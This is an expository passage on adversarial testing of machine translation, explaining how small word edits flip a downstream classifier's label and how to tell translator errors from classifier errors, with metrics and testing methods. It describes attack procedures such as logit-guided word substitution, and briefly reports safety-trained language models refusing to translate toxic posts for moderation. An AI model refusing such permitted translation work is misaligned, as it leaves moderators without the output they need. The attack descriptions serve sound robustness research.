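# Adversarial tests of translation systems: telling translation errors from classifier errors

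## What is being tested, and why a changed label is ambiguous

An adversarial test of a machine translation system makes a small edit to an input sentence and checks whether the output changes far more than the edit warrants. Most sentences have many correct translations, which makes two outputs hard to compare automatically. Some tests therefore add a classifier, a second model that sorts the translated text into classes, such as positive and negative film reviews. If a tiny edit to a review changes the label of its translation from negative to positive, the translation system has probably made a serious mistake, but the classifier may be wrong instead, or the edit may have changed what the review meant.

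### Translator, classifier and pipeline

The model under test is the translator T, which takes a sentence x in one language and produces its translation T(x) in another. The classifier F then assigns a label to the translated text. Together they form a pipeline whose output for x is F(T(x)).

Such pipelines are also used outside the laboratory, because labelled examples for training a classifier are plentiful in English and scarce in many other languages. It is often easier to translate a post into English and apply an English classifier than to build a new classifier for Amharic or Malayalam. *Translate, then Detect* (2025), a study from Meta's FAIR laboratory and two universities, tested this approach on toxic language in 17 languages. In 13 of 16 languages, the best translation pipeline separated toxic from harmless text better than the best original-language classifier when neither had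 been trained on data like the test posts. When the original-language classifiers had been trained on such data, the pipeline still did better in three of seven languages. Its advantage grew with translation quality.

Other results are less favourable. *From Native Memes to Global Moderation* (2026) found that translating the captions of hateful memes before detection lowered the scores of every model it tested. *SWARM* (2026), a dataset for detecting Russian propaganda in search results, used the small language model gpt-5-nano to translate documents from eight languages into English. Giving the classifiers the original text instead made little difference, changing their F1 score, a combined measure of missed cases and false alarms, by at most 0.02. In *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models*, Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen (2026) point out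 that a translator can introduce or obscure toxic content, and advise against treating translation as a neutral first step.

### How an attack on text works

The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines an adversarial example as an input that resembles an original one but changes a deployed model's prediction to suit the attacker. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the whole system, including its architecture and training data. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the model's internals and works by submitting inputs and examining the outputs. In translation research, the "attacker" is usually a tester looking for weaknesses.

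An attacker can change every pixel of an image by an amount too small to see, but can't change a sentence this way, so most attacks on text replace whole words. A typical word-replacement attack deletes each word in turn to find the ones that affect the output most. It then tries substitutes for those words, using either near neighbours in an embedding space (a numerical map that places words of similar use close together) or words that a language model predicts would fill the blank. It runs each variant through the model under attack and stops when one meets the attack's goal.

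The search usually relies on the classifier's logits, the raw scores that F computes for each class before converting them to probabilities. The label changes only when a different class gets the highest score, but the logits shift slightly with every substitution, so the attacker can see which substitutions bring the label closer to changing.

Sadrizadeh, Dolamic and Frossard applied this method to translators in *A Classification-Guided Approach for Adversarial Attacks against Neural Machine Translation* (2023; published at EACL in March 2024). Their attack, ACT ("Altering Class of Translation"), starts from a sentence x and looks for an altered sentence x' that stays natural and close in meaning to x, while F(T(x')) differs from F(T(x)). It needs only black-box access to both models. It is meant to attack the translator, but they also aimed versions of it at the whole pipeline and at the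 classifier alone.

The attack success rate is the share of attacked sentences for which the attack reaches its stated goal. ACT's goal is to change the translation's class, and Sadrizadeh and colleagues scored this with a classifier that played no part in the search. They tested Marian, a family of dedicated translation models, on translating English film reviews from the SST-2 dataset into French. The more successful of ACT's two versions reached 40.23%. The most successful of three earlier attacks, which aim to damage translations without regard to class, reached 10.21%.

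The other two numbers, BLEU and chrF, measure how much two texts overlap. BLEU counts the sequences of one to four words that a translation shares with a reference translation, and it penalises translations that are too short. Papineni (2002) pointed out in *Machine Translation Evaluation* that a translation with no words in common with the references scores 0, however fluent it is. chrF counts shared sequences of up to six characters, so words that share a stem get partial credit. Popović (2017) found in *CHRF++* that word-based scores were often too low for translations that people rated highly.

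ACT uses both scores in an unusual way, comparing T(x') with T(x) rather than with a human translation of x'. A low score therefore means that the two outputs differ, but not necessarily that T(x') is wrong, because x' is a different sentence and may well need different French.

### Two altered film reviews

One of the SST-2 reviews contains the phrase "unflinchingly bleak and desperate". Marian translated this faithfully as "Inébranlablement sombre et désespéré", and the French classifier labelled the translation negative. Sadrizadeh and colleagues give two altered versions of the phrase, both of which changed the label to positive.

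ACT replaced one word to produce "unflinchingly bleak and upsetting". Marian translated this as "Légère et bouleversante, sans fin", roughly "light and moving, endless", so "bleak" became "light". "Bouleversante" is a defensible translation of "upsetting" because it can mean either distressing or deeply moving, but next to "légère" it reads only as moving. A French reader would take the phrase as praise, so the classifier's positive label is right and the error is in the translation.

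The other alteration came from TextFooler, an existing word-replacement attack that this version of ACT builds on. It replaced two words, giving "unflinchingly melancholy and upsetting", which Marian translated as "Mélancolie et bouleversement inébranlables". Sadrizadeh and colleagues give the meaning of the French as "unwaveringly melancholy and turmoil" and count it as a correct translation. That is slightly generous, because the adjectives have become nouns, but the gloomy meaning is preserved. The translation was therefore good enough, and the error was the classifier's, because it still labelled the French positive.

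The two cases look much the same. In each, a small edit flipped the label, and the new translation shares only the word "et" with the original translation. BLEU is low for both. chrF would rate the melancholy version as closer to the original because "inébranlables" and "Inébranlablement" share a long run of letters, but that is luck. If Marian had produced another correct French word for "unflinchingly", the difference would have shrunk or vanished. To tell the cases apart, someone has to compare each translation with its English source.

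### Four explanations

When F(T(x')) differs from F(T(x)), there are four candidate explanations:

1. The alteration changed what the sentence means.
2. The translator mistranslated the altered sentence.
3. The classifier mislabelled an adequate translation.
4. The label was already unreliable on the unaltered text.

**A change of meaning** can be detected in the source language. Readers compare x with x' before they look at any translation, and if they would label the two differently, the new label may be correct. Sadrizadeh and colleagues ran an automatic version of this check on the SST-2 reviews attacked in the English-to-French test. An English sentiment classifier gave 72% of the altered sentences the same class as their originals. The other 28% may have changed meaning, but the classifier may also have mislabeled them, since it is 92% accurate on ordinary reviews and altered wording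 may cause more errors. A sentence can also keep its class while other parts of its meaning change, so confirming that the meaning survived takes a closer check.

To establish a **translator error**, a reader of both languages must find a mistake when comparing T(x') with x', and readers of the target language must agree with the new label for T(x'). The mistake alone is not enough, because Marian may garble a surname or use a clumsy verb without affecting the sentiment, in which case the label change must have another cause.

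Errors of this kind also happen without an attacker. In *The Impact of Indirect Machine Translation on Sentiment Classification*, Poncelas, Lohar and colleagues (2020) translated customer feedback with their own systems. The Spanish comment "seguro volveré", meaning "I will come back for sure", became "I will return insurance", because "seguro" can mean either "for sure" or "insurance". The translation made a happy customer sound unhappy. Someone who saw only the English would find the sentence odd but could not recover the compliment.

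In **a classifier error**, T(x') conveys x' adequately and readers of the target language would still give it the old label, but the classifier gives it a new one. A second classifier can help find such cases. If it keeps the old label, the first classifier is suspect. If both give the new label, that is only moderate evidence of a translation error, because classifiers with similar training can share weaknesses. Both classifiers in ACT's main experiments learned from the same translated reviews.

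**An unreliable label** can be detected before any attack begins. On unattacked SST-2 reviews, the two French classifiers were 88.88% and 90.94% accurate, so roughly one label in ten was wrong. A test that only compares labels before and after an edit would count an edit that corrects a wrong label as a successful attack. A correct label may also be unreliable if the logits of two classes are nearly equal, because almost any edit can then change it. Testers can identify these cases by checking F(T(x)) against a human label, recording the gap between the logits, and seeing whether harmless rewordings also flip the label.

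It is harder to say how much of this unreliability comes from the translator. Poncelas and colleagues found that a French classifier labeled 78.8% of French comments correctly, while an English classifier labeled 75.4% of the same comments correctly after translation. For Spanish the figures were 85.6% and 80.5%. The translator may not account for the whole drop, because the classifier changed along with the language. The English classifier was only 72.8% accurate on feedback customers wrote in English.

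Kara-Isitt, Khosla and Swift (2026) make a cleaner comparison in *Unseen Harm* by keeping the classifier fixed and changing the translator. They translated 125 Urdu posts into English twice, once with Google's system and once with NLLB, an open translation model, and had three language models label both versions as hateful, offensive or normal. Depending on the model, the two labels differed for 13.6% to 23.2% of the posts, even though there was no attack. The sample is small, but an attack success rate is hard to interpret without a baseline like this.

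Average scores can hide label changes in individual documents. *SWARM*'s F1 hardly moved between original and translated text, which is reassuring about the dataset as a whole, but many documents could still have changed label in opposite directions. Kara-Isitt and colleagues counted individual changes in their main experiment, on several thousand posts, and found that between 15.9% and 31.6% of posts received one label in the original and another in the model's own English translation. An adversarial test also works sentence by sentence, so the relevant figure is the share of individual labels that change.

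More than one explanation can apply to the same sentence. ACT changed "a solidly entertaining little film" into "a solidly goofy little film", and Marian's French described the film as "complètement dégueulasse", roughly "completely disgusting". "Goofy" is not a synonym for "entertaining", so the meaning changed, but not nearly enough to justify the French. A tester who checked only the English might discard the case, and one who checked only the translation would count the whole change in meaning as Marian's error.

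### Who needs which answer

The developer of T wants to know how often it mistranslates. The "light and moving" example is useful for this because it shows a bug in T, while the melancholy review is noise. If most of the successes in a test resemble the melancholy review, a high success rate is a poor reason to retrain T.

The two cases have the opposite implications for the classifier's developer. The melancholy review exposes a weakness in F, so adding its French translation to the training data with a negative label would be sensible. But adding "Légère et bouleversante" with a negative label would train the classifier to label praise as criticism.

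For the operator of a pipeline, such as a team that moderates posts in many languages, a positive label on a negative review is a failure whether the translation system or the classifier caused it. The overall rate of wrong labels measures how exposed the service is, but to repair it the operator must also know which component to replace. *Translate, then Detect* includes a case in which a better classifier would not have helped. Language models with safety training sometimes refused to translate toxic posts, so the classifier never received the text it was supposed to judge. Additional training on translation lowered the refusal rate in every language.

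The operator also cannot choose a translator by its BLEU score alone. In experiments by Poncelas and colleagues, the English-to-Spanish translator scored much higher on BLEU than the English-to-French one (40.13 against 31.77), yet the pipeline that ended in Spanish was slightly less accurate (67.3% against 68.3%). The two pipelines also used different classifiers, which may explain the reversal.

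If the alteration changed the meaning, none of the three has learned of a fault. Labels that were unreliable from the start are mostly a problem for the operator, and an urgent one, because ordinary users will run into those errors even without an attacker.

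## Checking that the altered sentence keeps its meaning

A photograph of a dog still shows a dog after an attacker adds faint noise, so an image classifier that then labels it "cat" is wrong. But the correct translation of a sentence depends on every word, so replacing one word can require a different translation.

*A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation* (Zou, Huang and colleagues, 2019) gives an example from an earlier attack, which changed "Two man are playing on the street corner" to "Two man are playing frisbee in the park". The German output became "Zwei Männer spielen frisbee im park". This would score badly against a reference translation of the original sentence, but it is a correct translation of the new one. Much smaller edits also change what the correct translation is. One of ACT's altered film reviews says that a scene "used" clips from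 another film where the original says "uses", so the French verb has to change tense too. A lower score against the old reference is therefore not evidence of a translation error until someone has checked how much the meaning of the source sentence changed.

### Meaning kept in the source and lost in the target

Michel, Li and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, proposed that an adversarial example should preserve meaning in the source language and destroy it in the target language. A translator should turn two sentences with the same meaning into two outputs with the same meaning, so if it doesn't, the translator is at fault. Without the requirement to preserve source meaning, they point out, "he's very friendly" would be a valid alteration of "he's very adversarial".

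They measure the two halves separately. Source similarity, s(x, x'), is how close the altered sentence is to the original, from 0 to 1. The relative target decrease, d, is the share of its score that the translation loses. If y is a reference translation of the original sentence, then

d = [s(y, T(x)) − s(y, T(x'))] / s(y, T(x))

and d counts as 0 if the new output happens to score higher than the old one. Dividing by the original score makes languages easier to compare. French-to-English translations tend to start with higher scores than Czech-to-English ones, so they have further to fall.

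Where a single number is needed, Michel and colleagues add the two:

S = s(x, x') + d

An attack succeeds if S is above 1, which means that the loss in the translation, d, is greater than the loss in the source sentence, 1 − s(x, x'). A successful attack therefore scores higher than leaving the sentence unchanged, which gives a source similarity of 1, a decrease of 0 and an S of exactly 1.

In one of their successful examples, a French sentence about lawsuits had a source similarity of 0.81 after three misspellings ("Ilss", "dierctement" and "engagaent"). The English output shrank from a full sentence to "de plus.", a relative decrease of 0.84, so S was 1.65.

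An edit can pass even when it changes the source sentence too much, if the decrease is large enough. For example, a source similarity of 0.3 and a decrease of 0.8 give an S of 1.1, which passes, but an edit that drastic has probably changed what the translator ought to produce. Michel and colleagues therefore recommend reporting both numbers, not just S.

### Which score agrees with readers

The formulas work with any measure of similarity. Michel and colleagues treat human judgment as the standard, and asked raters to compare the meaning of two sentences on a six-point scale:

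- 0: the meanings are completely different, or one sentence is meaningless
- 1: the topic is the same but the meaning differs
- 2: some key information differs
- 3: the key information is the same but details differ
- 4: the meaning is essentially the same, with some unnatural wording
- 5: the meaning is essentially the same and both sentences are well formed

Michel and colleagues had raters compare 900 original French sentences with altered versions, and 1,200 English reference translations with system outputs. Two people rated each pair, and a third decided where they disagreed. The ratings were then correlated with three automatic scores: BLEU, chrF and METEOR. METEOR matches words between two sentences and gives credit for shared stems and synonyms. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect agreement.

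chrF came out best in both languages. On the French source sentences its correlation was 0.586, against 0.440 for METEOR and 0.415 for BLEU. On the English side the figures were 0.497, 0.478 and 0.357, and chrF's lead over METEOR there was too small to be statistically significant. These are moderate correlations at best. For French sentences altered only by swapping letters, chrF's correlation was just 0.383.

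Both halves of S can be wrong for the same sentence. In one example, swapping letters turned "C'était en Juillet 1969" into "C'étiat en Jiullet 1969", which a French reader would understand at once. The translator rendered the original as "This was in July 1969." and the altered version as "This is. in 1969.", losing the month. Yet chrF gave a source similarity of only 0.54 and showed no loss in translation quality, probably because the reference also begins with "This is". Michel and colleagues list this as an unsuccessful attack, although it looks successful by their own criterion.

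Overlap scores can also be high when the meaning has changed. Zou and colleagues added random noise to Chinese sentences, and the results scored 0.892 against the originals on a character-level version of BLEU. Human raters, using the scale above, gave them about 1.4 out of 5. Sentences altered by Zou and colleagues' own attack had a lower overlap, about 0.80, but were rated near 3.8. Changing one character in a Chinese sentence often changes a whole word, so high character overlap is weak evidence that the meaning is preserved.

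### Three attacks compared

Michel and colleagues tested three ways of replacing up to three words in a sentence. The unconstrained attack could use any word. The nearest-neighbour attack could use only the ten words closest to the original in the translator's embedding space. The third attack could only swap letters inside a word or, failing that, repeat its last letter. The table gives one example of each attack and the average scores for a French-to-English Transformer translator that treated each word as a unit.

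| Attack | "Pourquoi faire cela ?" becomes | Source similarity | Relative decrease | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | "construisant faire cela ?" | 0.732 | 0.247 | 0.979 |
| Nearest-neighbour words | "interrogez faire cela ?" | 0.779 | 0.186 | 0.965 |
| Character swaps | "Puorquoi faire cela ?" | 0.870 | 0.218 | 1.088 |

Only the character swaps passed the check for preserved meaning. The unconstrained attack did the most damage to the translations, but it damaged the French source sentences slightly more than the translations. Its example turns "Why do this?" into "building do this?", which has no good translation. The nearest-neighbour example, "interrogate do this?", has the same problem.

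The success of letter swaps depends partly on the test's design. Each swap had to produce a word outside the translator's vocabulary, so a translator that works in whole words received an unknown word every time. Against a Transformer that splits words into smaller pieces, S fell to 1.058. chrF also favours letter swaps, since a word with two letters swapped still shares most of its letters with the original. For Czech and German, METEOR scores for similarity to the original were higher for the nearest-neighbour sentences than for the letter-swapped ones.

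The threshold also doesn't sharply separate passes from failures. The unconstrained attack barely passed against one of the other French-to-English translators, with a score of 1.005, and could easily have failed under a different similarity score.

### Putting two languages on one scale

S adds a loss in one language to a loss in another, which only makes sense if similarity scores are comparable between the two. Merkhofer, Henderson and colleagues found that these scores often aren't comparable in *Practical Attacks on Machine Translation Using Paraphrase* (2022). They compared a news headline about prostate cancer surgery with the first sentence of the article, in four languages. The two texts have nearly the same meaning in each language, but their chrF score was 0.89 in English, 0.96 in Czech, 0.48 in German and 0.24 in Chinese.

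Suppose an attack changed the English headline into that first sentence, and a translator rendered both into Chinese exactly as the human translators did. Source similarity would be 0.89. The headline's translation would match the reference perfectly, the altered sentence's translation would score 0.24 against the same reference, and the relative decrease would be 0.76. S would be 1.65, the same as for the French sentence that was reduced to "de plus.", even though the translator made no mistake.

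Merkhofer and colleagues corrected for this by converting every chrF score to its English equivalent:

1. They took sentences that existed in all the languages and drew random pairs of fragments from them. Each draw used the same sentences and the same relative positions in every language, so the pairs covered roughly the same meanings.
2. They computed chrF for every pair, separately in each language.
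3. For each language they drew a curve showing what share of pairs scored above any given value.
4. To convert a Chinese score, they read off the share of Chinese pairs above it, then found the English score that the same share of English pairs exceeded.

The method is like comparing marks from two exams by rank. Converting scores to the English scale raised the average chrF of one English-to-Chinese translator from 27.9 to 42.6, while the scores of the German and Czech translators moved by about one point or less. The method corrects each language's scale as a whole, but not individual sentences. It would do little to narrow the gap between 0.48 in German and 0.96 in Czech for the prostate cancer pair, because those two scales were already close to the English one.

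Merkhofer and colleagues then used paraphrases to attack eight translators, testing whether an attack built by consulting one translator would also work on another. Of the 56 combinations, 31 succeeded with ordinary chrF and 16 with calibrated scores, which were used both to choose the paraphrases and to judge the results. When the attacker had no reference translations and relied on the translator's own output, calibration reduced the number of successes from 9 to 2. Many of the successes that disappeared with calibration had exploited the mismatch between scales rather than a weakness in a translator.

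After calibration, S for the 56 transfers averaged between 0.95 and 1.02, so a small change of scale could move an attack between passing and failing. Attacks tested on the translator they were built for did better, and all eight passed with or without calibration. In one failure, inserting a stray "'s" into a long sentence about the New York Times left source similarity at 0.99, but one translator produced a German sentence meaning "The Times is an American actress".

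More recent scores have the same problem. *XQ-MEval* (2026) tests them on translations from English into nine languages. The language model GPT-4o inserted a known number of serious errors into each translation, and native speakers checked them. Translations with the same number of errors received different scores in different languages, and the scores also fell at different rates as errors increased. The different rates matter most for S, because dividing by the original score, as Michel and colleagues do, corrects for different starting points but not for different rates of decline. To correct for these differences, *XQ-MEval* normalises scores within each language before combining them.

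### Leaving the checked word alone

A tester can leave one word unaltered and check only that word, rather than measure similarity across the whole sentence. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2024) developed this approach in *Rethinking Targeted Adversarial Attacks for Neural Machine Translation* after examining attacks that try to make a particular word appear in or disappear from a translation. Researchers usually judge the success of such attacks against the reference for the original sentence, which assumes that the alteration kept the meaning. But an attack can make the Chinese word for "sleeping" appear by adding "sleeping" to the English sentence, in which case the word belongs in the translation.

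Wu and colleagues used a bilingual dictionary to check the supposed successes and judged between 25% and 68% of them invalid, depending on the attack. Seq2Sick, a well-known method, had a success rate of 59.17%, but 44.22% of its adversarial examples were invalid. Counting only valid examples reduces its success rate to about 33%.

Under their stricter rule, the tester picks a word in the source sentence and alters only the other words. The attack succeeds if the output contains none of the dictionary's translations of the chosen word. The altered sentence must also remain fluent and meaningful, because the chosen word may no longer have a definite meaning in a jumble of words.

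ACT's "bleak and upsetting" example fits this rule well, because the attack left "bleak" alone and the translator still got it wrong.

The requirement that the sentence stay meaningful is harder to enforce. Wu and colleagues' attack succeeded on 72.91% of its test cases against a Transformer translator. People who rated 100 of its altered sentences found 34% meaningful, 60% mediocre and 6% meaningless.

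Checking against the dictionary can also miss errors. The dictionary lists every sense of a word, so a translation that picks the wrong sense still counts as correct. The Spanish comment translated as "I will return insurance" would pass, because "insurance" is one translation of "seguro". An accurate paraphrase of the chosen word, however, would fail.

### Comparing the size of the two changes

In *Machine Translation Models Stand Strong in the Face of Adversarial Attacks*, Burnyshev, Kostenok and Zaytsev (2023) compared the similarity between the original and altered sentences with the similarity between their translations, without using a reference translation. They argue that if both similarities fall by the same amount, the translator has faithfully translated a distorted sentence and the attack has failed. For most attacks, output changes were roughly proportional to input changes,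 and they concluded that current translators were only slightly vulnerable. Attacks on individual characters were the most effective.

The gap between their two similarities equals S − 1 if the translator's own output T(x) replaces the reference. For the three main attacks they compared, the gap in chrF was 0.09, 0.13 and 0.25, so S would be 1.09, 1.13 and 1.25, and all three would pass. But every gap was between −0.01 and 0 on BERTScore, which compares learned representations of the words instead of their spelling, so by that measure none of the attacks succeeded.

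Burnyshev and colleagues did not calibrate the chrF scales for English and Russian, the languages in many of these tests, so the chrF gaps may partly reflect a difference between those scales. Some of the inputs were also barely English. Their example of random typos turns "Cars get many more miles to the gallon" into "arCs egt myna emro ielsm to het gllnoa". The translator returned a similar string of scrambled letters, which few testers would call a fault.

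The BERTScore result does not prove robustness either. The average gap can be near zero when most translations are good and a few are disastrous, and adversarial tests are meant to find those few. A change in the source sentence and a change in its translation can also be equal in size without the second being a translation of the first.

ACT's published figures don't allow even this comparison. Sadrizadeh and colleagues measured source similarity with a sentence encoder, a model that turns each sentence into a list of numbers. The average was 0.84 for the version of ACT built on TextFooler. The translations had an average chrF of 56.11 out of 100, but subtracting 0.56 from 0.84 would not be meaningful because the two scores measure similarity in different ways.

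### What readers make of replaced words

The 0.84 also needs a human check, because sentence encoders often score this kind of word replacement higher than readers do. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) tested TextFooler on classifiers and asked people whether its changes preserved the meaning of the text. They argue that this is a better question than whether two texts are "similar", since people may call sentences similar just because they differ by a few words. One alteration changed a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". On a scale from 1 to 5, where 4 meant "agree" that the meaning was preserved, TextFooler's alterations averaged 3.28.

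When Morris and colleagues tightened TextFooler's limits to match human judgment and added a grammar check, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%. That result concerns attacks on classifiers and may not hold for ACT. But ACT takes its limits on word replacement from TextFooler, and Sadrizadeh and colleagues did not ask readers about the altered English.

Other studies support this. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) found that crowdworkers tended to disagree that the replacements preserved meaning, for every attack tested and whether or not they saw the surrounding words. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang, 2022) found that four common replacement methods produce many invalid substitutes, and that filtering by embedding similarity does not reliably remove them. A stricter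 threshold on the encoder's score therefore does not fully solve the problem.

Some testers now use a language model for this check instead. *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026) offers suitable criteria, which require each text to entail the other, with no key information missing and nothing irrelevant added. *perturber* (2026), a service that generates altered texts, pairs a language-model judge with a measure of how much the wording changed, so that nearly identical texts don't inflate the result. The service is designed to preserve meaning, but if the judge is right, only 74% of its word-level changes did so, compared with 100% of its formatting changes.

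### ACT's check on the class of the source

When a test uses a classifier, the altered sentence need not keep its full meaning. *Brittlebench* (2026), a benchmark of how sensitive language models are to rewording, treats two inputs as equivalent if they have the same correct answer. This criterion doesn't help when the answer is a translation, because almost any rewording can change it. But when the answer is a sentiment label, many rewordings leave it unchanged, and the tester only has to check that the original label is still correct for the altered review.

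Sadrizadeh and colleagues' English classifier, which gave 72% of the altered reviews the same class as their originals, is a check of this kind. They also built it into the search, so that the attack accepted an alteration only if the classifier kept the original class. This lowered the success rate from 40.23% to 33.92%, a relative drop of about 16%. The drop is smaller than the 28% of altered reviews that had failed the check, presumably because the search could often find another substitute when the first failed.

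The lower figure is the better one to quote for ACT, but it is still likely to be too high. A search that uses the English classifier will tend to find sentences that this classifier gets wrong, including some whose sentiment has changed. Every accepted sentence keeps its class according to that classifier, which is weak evidence of how readers would label it. A second English classifier, not used in the search, would give a fairer estimate, just as ACT already uses a second French classifier to score the translations.

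One MR review says of a comedy that "it's nothing we haven't seen before from murphy", and ACT replaced "nothing" with "material". The sentence now says the film offers something new instead of something familiar. The review is still favourable, so it should pass a check on sentiment, but comparing the new translation with the old reference would be unfair. The multilingual translation model, mBART50, still failed, because its French output means "There is nothing else to do, but there is nothing else to do."

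### The "goofy" film

The review in which "a solidly entertaining little film" became "a solidly goofy little film" is harder to classify. "Goofy" can be praise, as in another review in the MR dataset that begins "goofy, nutty, consistently funny" and is labelled positive, but it can also be a mild complaint. The altered sentence doesn't make clear which is meant, so some readers would probably keep the positive label and others would not.

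The pair would probably get a 2 on Michel and colleagues' scale, because the main thing the reviewer says about the film has changed. It therefore fails a test of full meaning preservation, though the class may well be unchanged. Wu and colleagues' rule doesn't help, because the word the translator got wrong is the one the attack replaced. Comparing the size of the changes doesn't help either, because one word changed in English and only two in French.

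The tester should record separate verdicts on the altered English and on its translation. For the first, readers who have not seen the French should label the altered English. If they disagree, the tester should mark the case as doubtful and report the success rate both with and without such cases. For the second, "dégueulasse" ("disgusting") is not an acceptable translation of "goofy" under either reading of the English sentence.

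*Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (Zogaj, Hütteneder and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to rewrite English texts so that they become harder to translate. It requires only a loose similarity to the original, a score of at least 0.70 from a sentence encoder, because rewarding closer matches led the model to make minimal edits. In one example, an attempt "to flog poshness to the little people" became an attempt at "slumming it with the common folk", which changes the meaning from selling luxury to ordinary people to mixing with them. This does not invalidate the paper's result, because it scores each translation against the rewritten source, without a reference translation. By contrast, a test that compares F(T(x')) with the label of the original review is valid only if the altered review still deserves that label.

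## Judging a translation when the old reference no longer fits

A test dataset supplies reference translations of the original sentences, but not of the sentences an attack makes from them. If an alteration changes the meaning, even slightly, the tester needs another way to decide whether T(x') is right. A professional could translate each altered sentence, but an attack can produce thousands, so testers have tried cheaper substitutes.

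### Comparing the new translation with the old one

ACT uses T(x), the translator's own output for the original sentence, as the substitute reference. This takes no extra computation, because the attack has already produced T(x), but comparing T(x') with T(x) detects any change in the translation, whether or not it is an error. *TransFool* (2023), which presents another attack on translators, points out that some of the change is just the alteration carried over into the target language, and only the rest is a loss of quality.

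The comparison can also miss an error. Suppose an attacker adds a word to the Spanish comment "seguro volveré" ("I'll surely come back"), and the translator renders "seguro" as "insurance" both before and after the change. The two outputs would be almost identical even though both are wrong.

### Translating back into the source language

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Crafting Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, proposed comparing the altered sentence with itself after a round trip. T translates x' into the target language, a second model G translates the result back, and the tester checks how much of x' survived. Some loss is normal, so the original sentence makes the same trip for comparison. If s is the BLEU score between two sentences, the relative loss is

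r = [s(x, G(T(x))) − s(x', G(T(x')))] / s(x, G(T(x)))

If the original scores 0.6 after round-trip translation and the altered sentence scores 0.3, then r is 0.5. An alteration counts as a successful attack when r exceeds a threshold. It can change the meaning by any amount, since the test doesn't compare x' with x or with the old reference. Zhang and colleagues also built an attack that made several translators fail with small alterations, and it worked on the online translators of Baidu and Bing too.

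The weakness is that G also makes mistakes. *Generating Authentic Adversarial Examples beyond Meaning-preserving with Doubly Round-trip Translation* (Lai, Yang and colleagues, 2022) gives a Chinese sentence in which the attack replaced "huge" with "light". T translated the new sentence well, but G turned the good English into poor Chinese, so BLEU fell and the test wrongly counted this as an error by T. Zhang and colleagues had tried to prevent this by training G further on the test sets, but Lai and colleagues found that the problem remained.

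Their remedy is a second round trip that starts in the target language. G translates T(x') back, T translates that forward again, and the tester compares the result with T(x'). If G translated T(x') well, most of it should reappear in the result. An alteration therefore counts only if the first trip loses a lot and the second loses little. The second loss is again measured relative to a normal trip, which here starts from the reference translation.

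This filter is loose. In all their experiments, Lai and colleagues accepted a relative loss of up to 0.5 on the second trip, which leaves room for many mistakes by G. The second trip also uses T again, so a new mistake by T can make the tester discard a genuine case.

Neither trip catches errors that G hides. "I will return insurance" is a bad mistranslation, but "seguro" is a normal Spanish word for "insurance", so a back-translator could easily restore the original word. The first trip would then show little loss, and the case would never reach the second. The method is more likely to catch the error in ACT's "light and moving" translation, because "légère" is unlikely to come back as "bleak".

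The method needs a second translator for every language pair, and three translations of each altered sentence if the tester uses both trips.

### Testing whether translations are consistent

Software engineers often have to test programs whose correct output nobody knows. One approach, metamorphic testing, checks a relation that should hold between several outputs. For example, the square root of 400 should be ten times the square root of 4, so a program that breaks this rule has a bug even if the tester can't compute either root.

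He, Meister and Su (2019), in *Structure-Invariant Testing for Machine Translation*, applied this to sentences that differ by one word, on the assumption that their translations should have the same grammatical structure. Their test works as follows:

1. A language model replaces one noun or adjective in a sentence with other words that fit the context.
2. The translator under test translates every version.
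3. A parser works out the grammatical relations between the words of each translation.
4. If a translation's relations differ from those of the original translation by more than a threshold, the test reports the pair for a person to check.

Google Translate correctly translated "I live on campus with smart people" and "I live on campus with cute people" into Chinese. With "tall people", the Chinese meant "I live on campus, I am tall". The three English sentences can differ in meaning because the test compares only structure.

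The test used 200 sentences from CNN articles, and 69.5% of its reports for Google and 70% of those for Bing contained a real error. These figures slightly overstate how well the alterations work as attacks, because a report also counted as correct if the error was in the translation of the original sentence. He and colleagues found 55 such errors for Google and 60 for Bing, which the alterations exposed but did not cause.

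In *Testing Machine Translation via Referential Transparency* (2020), He, Meister and Su tried the opposite of their earlier approach, keeping the words and changing the context. They extracted a noun phrase from a sentence, had it translated both alone and in context, and counted the words of the first translation that were missing from the second. Bing translated "a movie based on Bad Blood" correctly on its own, but its Chinese translation of "Holmes in a movie based on Bad Blood" meant "Holmes' blood becomes bad based on a movie".

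On the same 200 sentences, 79.3% of the reports for Google and 78.3% of those for Bing contained an error. Most false alarms came from words with two good translations, such as "parts" in "other parts of the world". Ignoring differences of up to two Chinese characters raised precision to 94% (115 of 122 reports). Ignoring differences of up to five raised it to 100% but left only 13 reports.

These tests are quick to run. The noun-phrase test took about 13 seconds per 100 sentences with Google's translator and 73 with Bing's, plus the time people spent checking the reports. But precision doesn't count the errors a test misses, and consistent errors are the easiest to miss, because both tests pass a phrase that the translator always gets wrong in the same way. Structure is also a weak guide to sentiment. The French for the "goofy" film differs from the original translation by two words and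 probably has the same grammar, so the structural test would probably have passed "dégueulasse" ("disgusting").

The precision figures also depend on how bad the translator is. When He and colleagues reran the structural test for their second paper, precision was between 62.7% and 70.5%. They attributed the difference from their earlier results to updates at Google and Bing. Precision would probably be lower still against a much better translator, because it would make fewer real errors but produce just as many harmless rewordings.

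### Why the source has to be in the comparison

Consistency tests and reference-based scores don't check whether a translation matches the source sentence. Gain, Appicharla and Ekbal (2026) argue in *Source-Free MT Evaluation Is Not MT Evaluation* that leaving out the source is a mistake even when the reference is good. Their example is "Ravi told Mohan that his proposal had been rejected", where "his" could mean either man. A human translator may choose one of them, whether or not they have to. If the reference says that the proposal was Mohan's, a translation that keeps the ambiguity loses marks, even though it is more faithful to the English.

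The argument is stronger for an altered sentence, because the old reference translates the original sentence instead. Giving a modern metric the altered sentence, its translation and the old reference may not be enough. Gain and colleagues tested how such metrics weigh their inputs. They took 6,902 good translations in 14 language directions and replaced first the source sentence and then the reference with one from an unrelated example.

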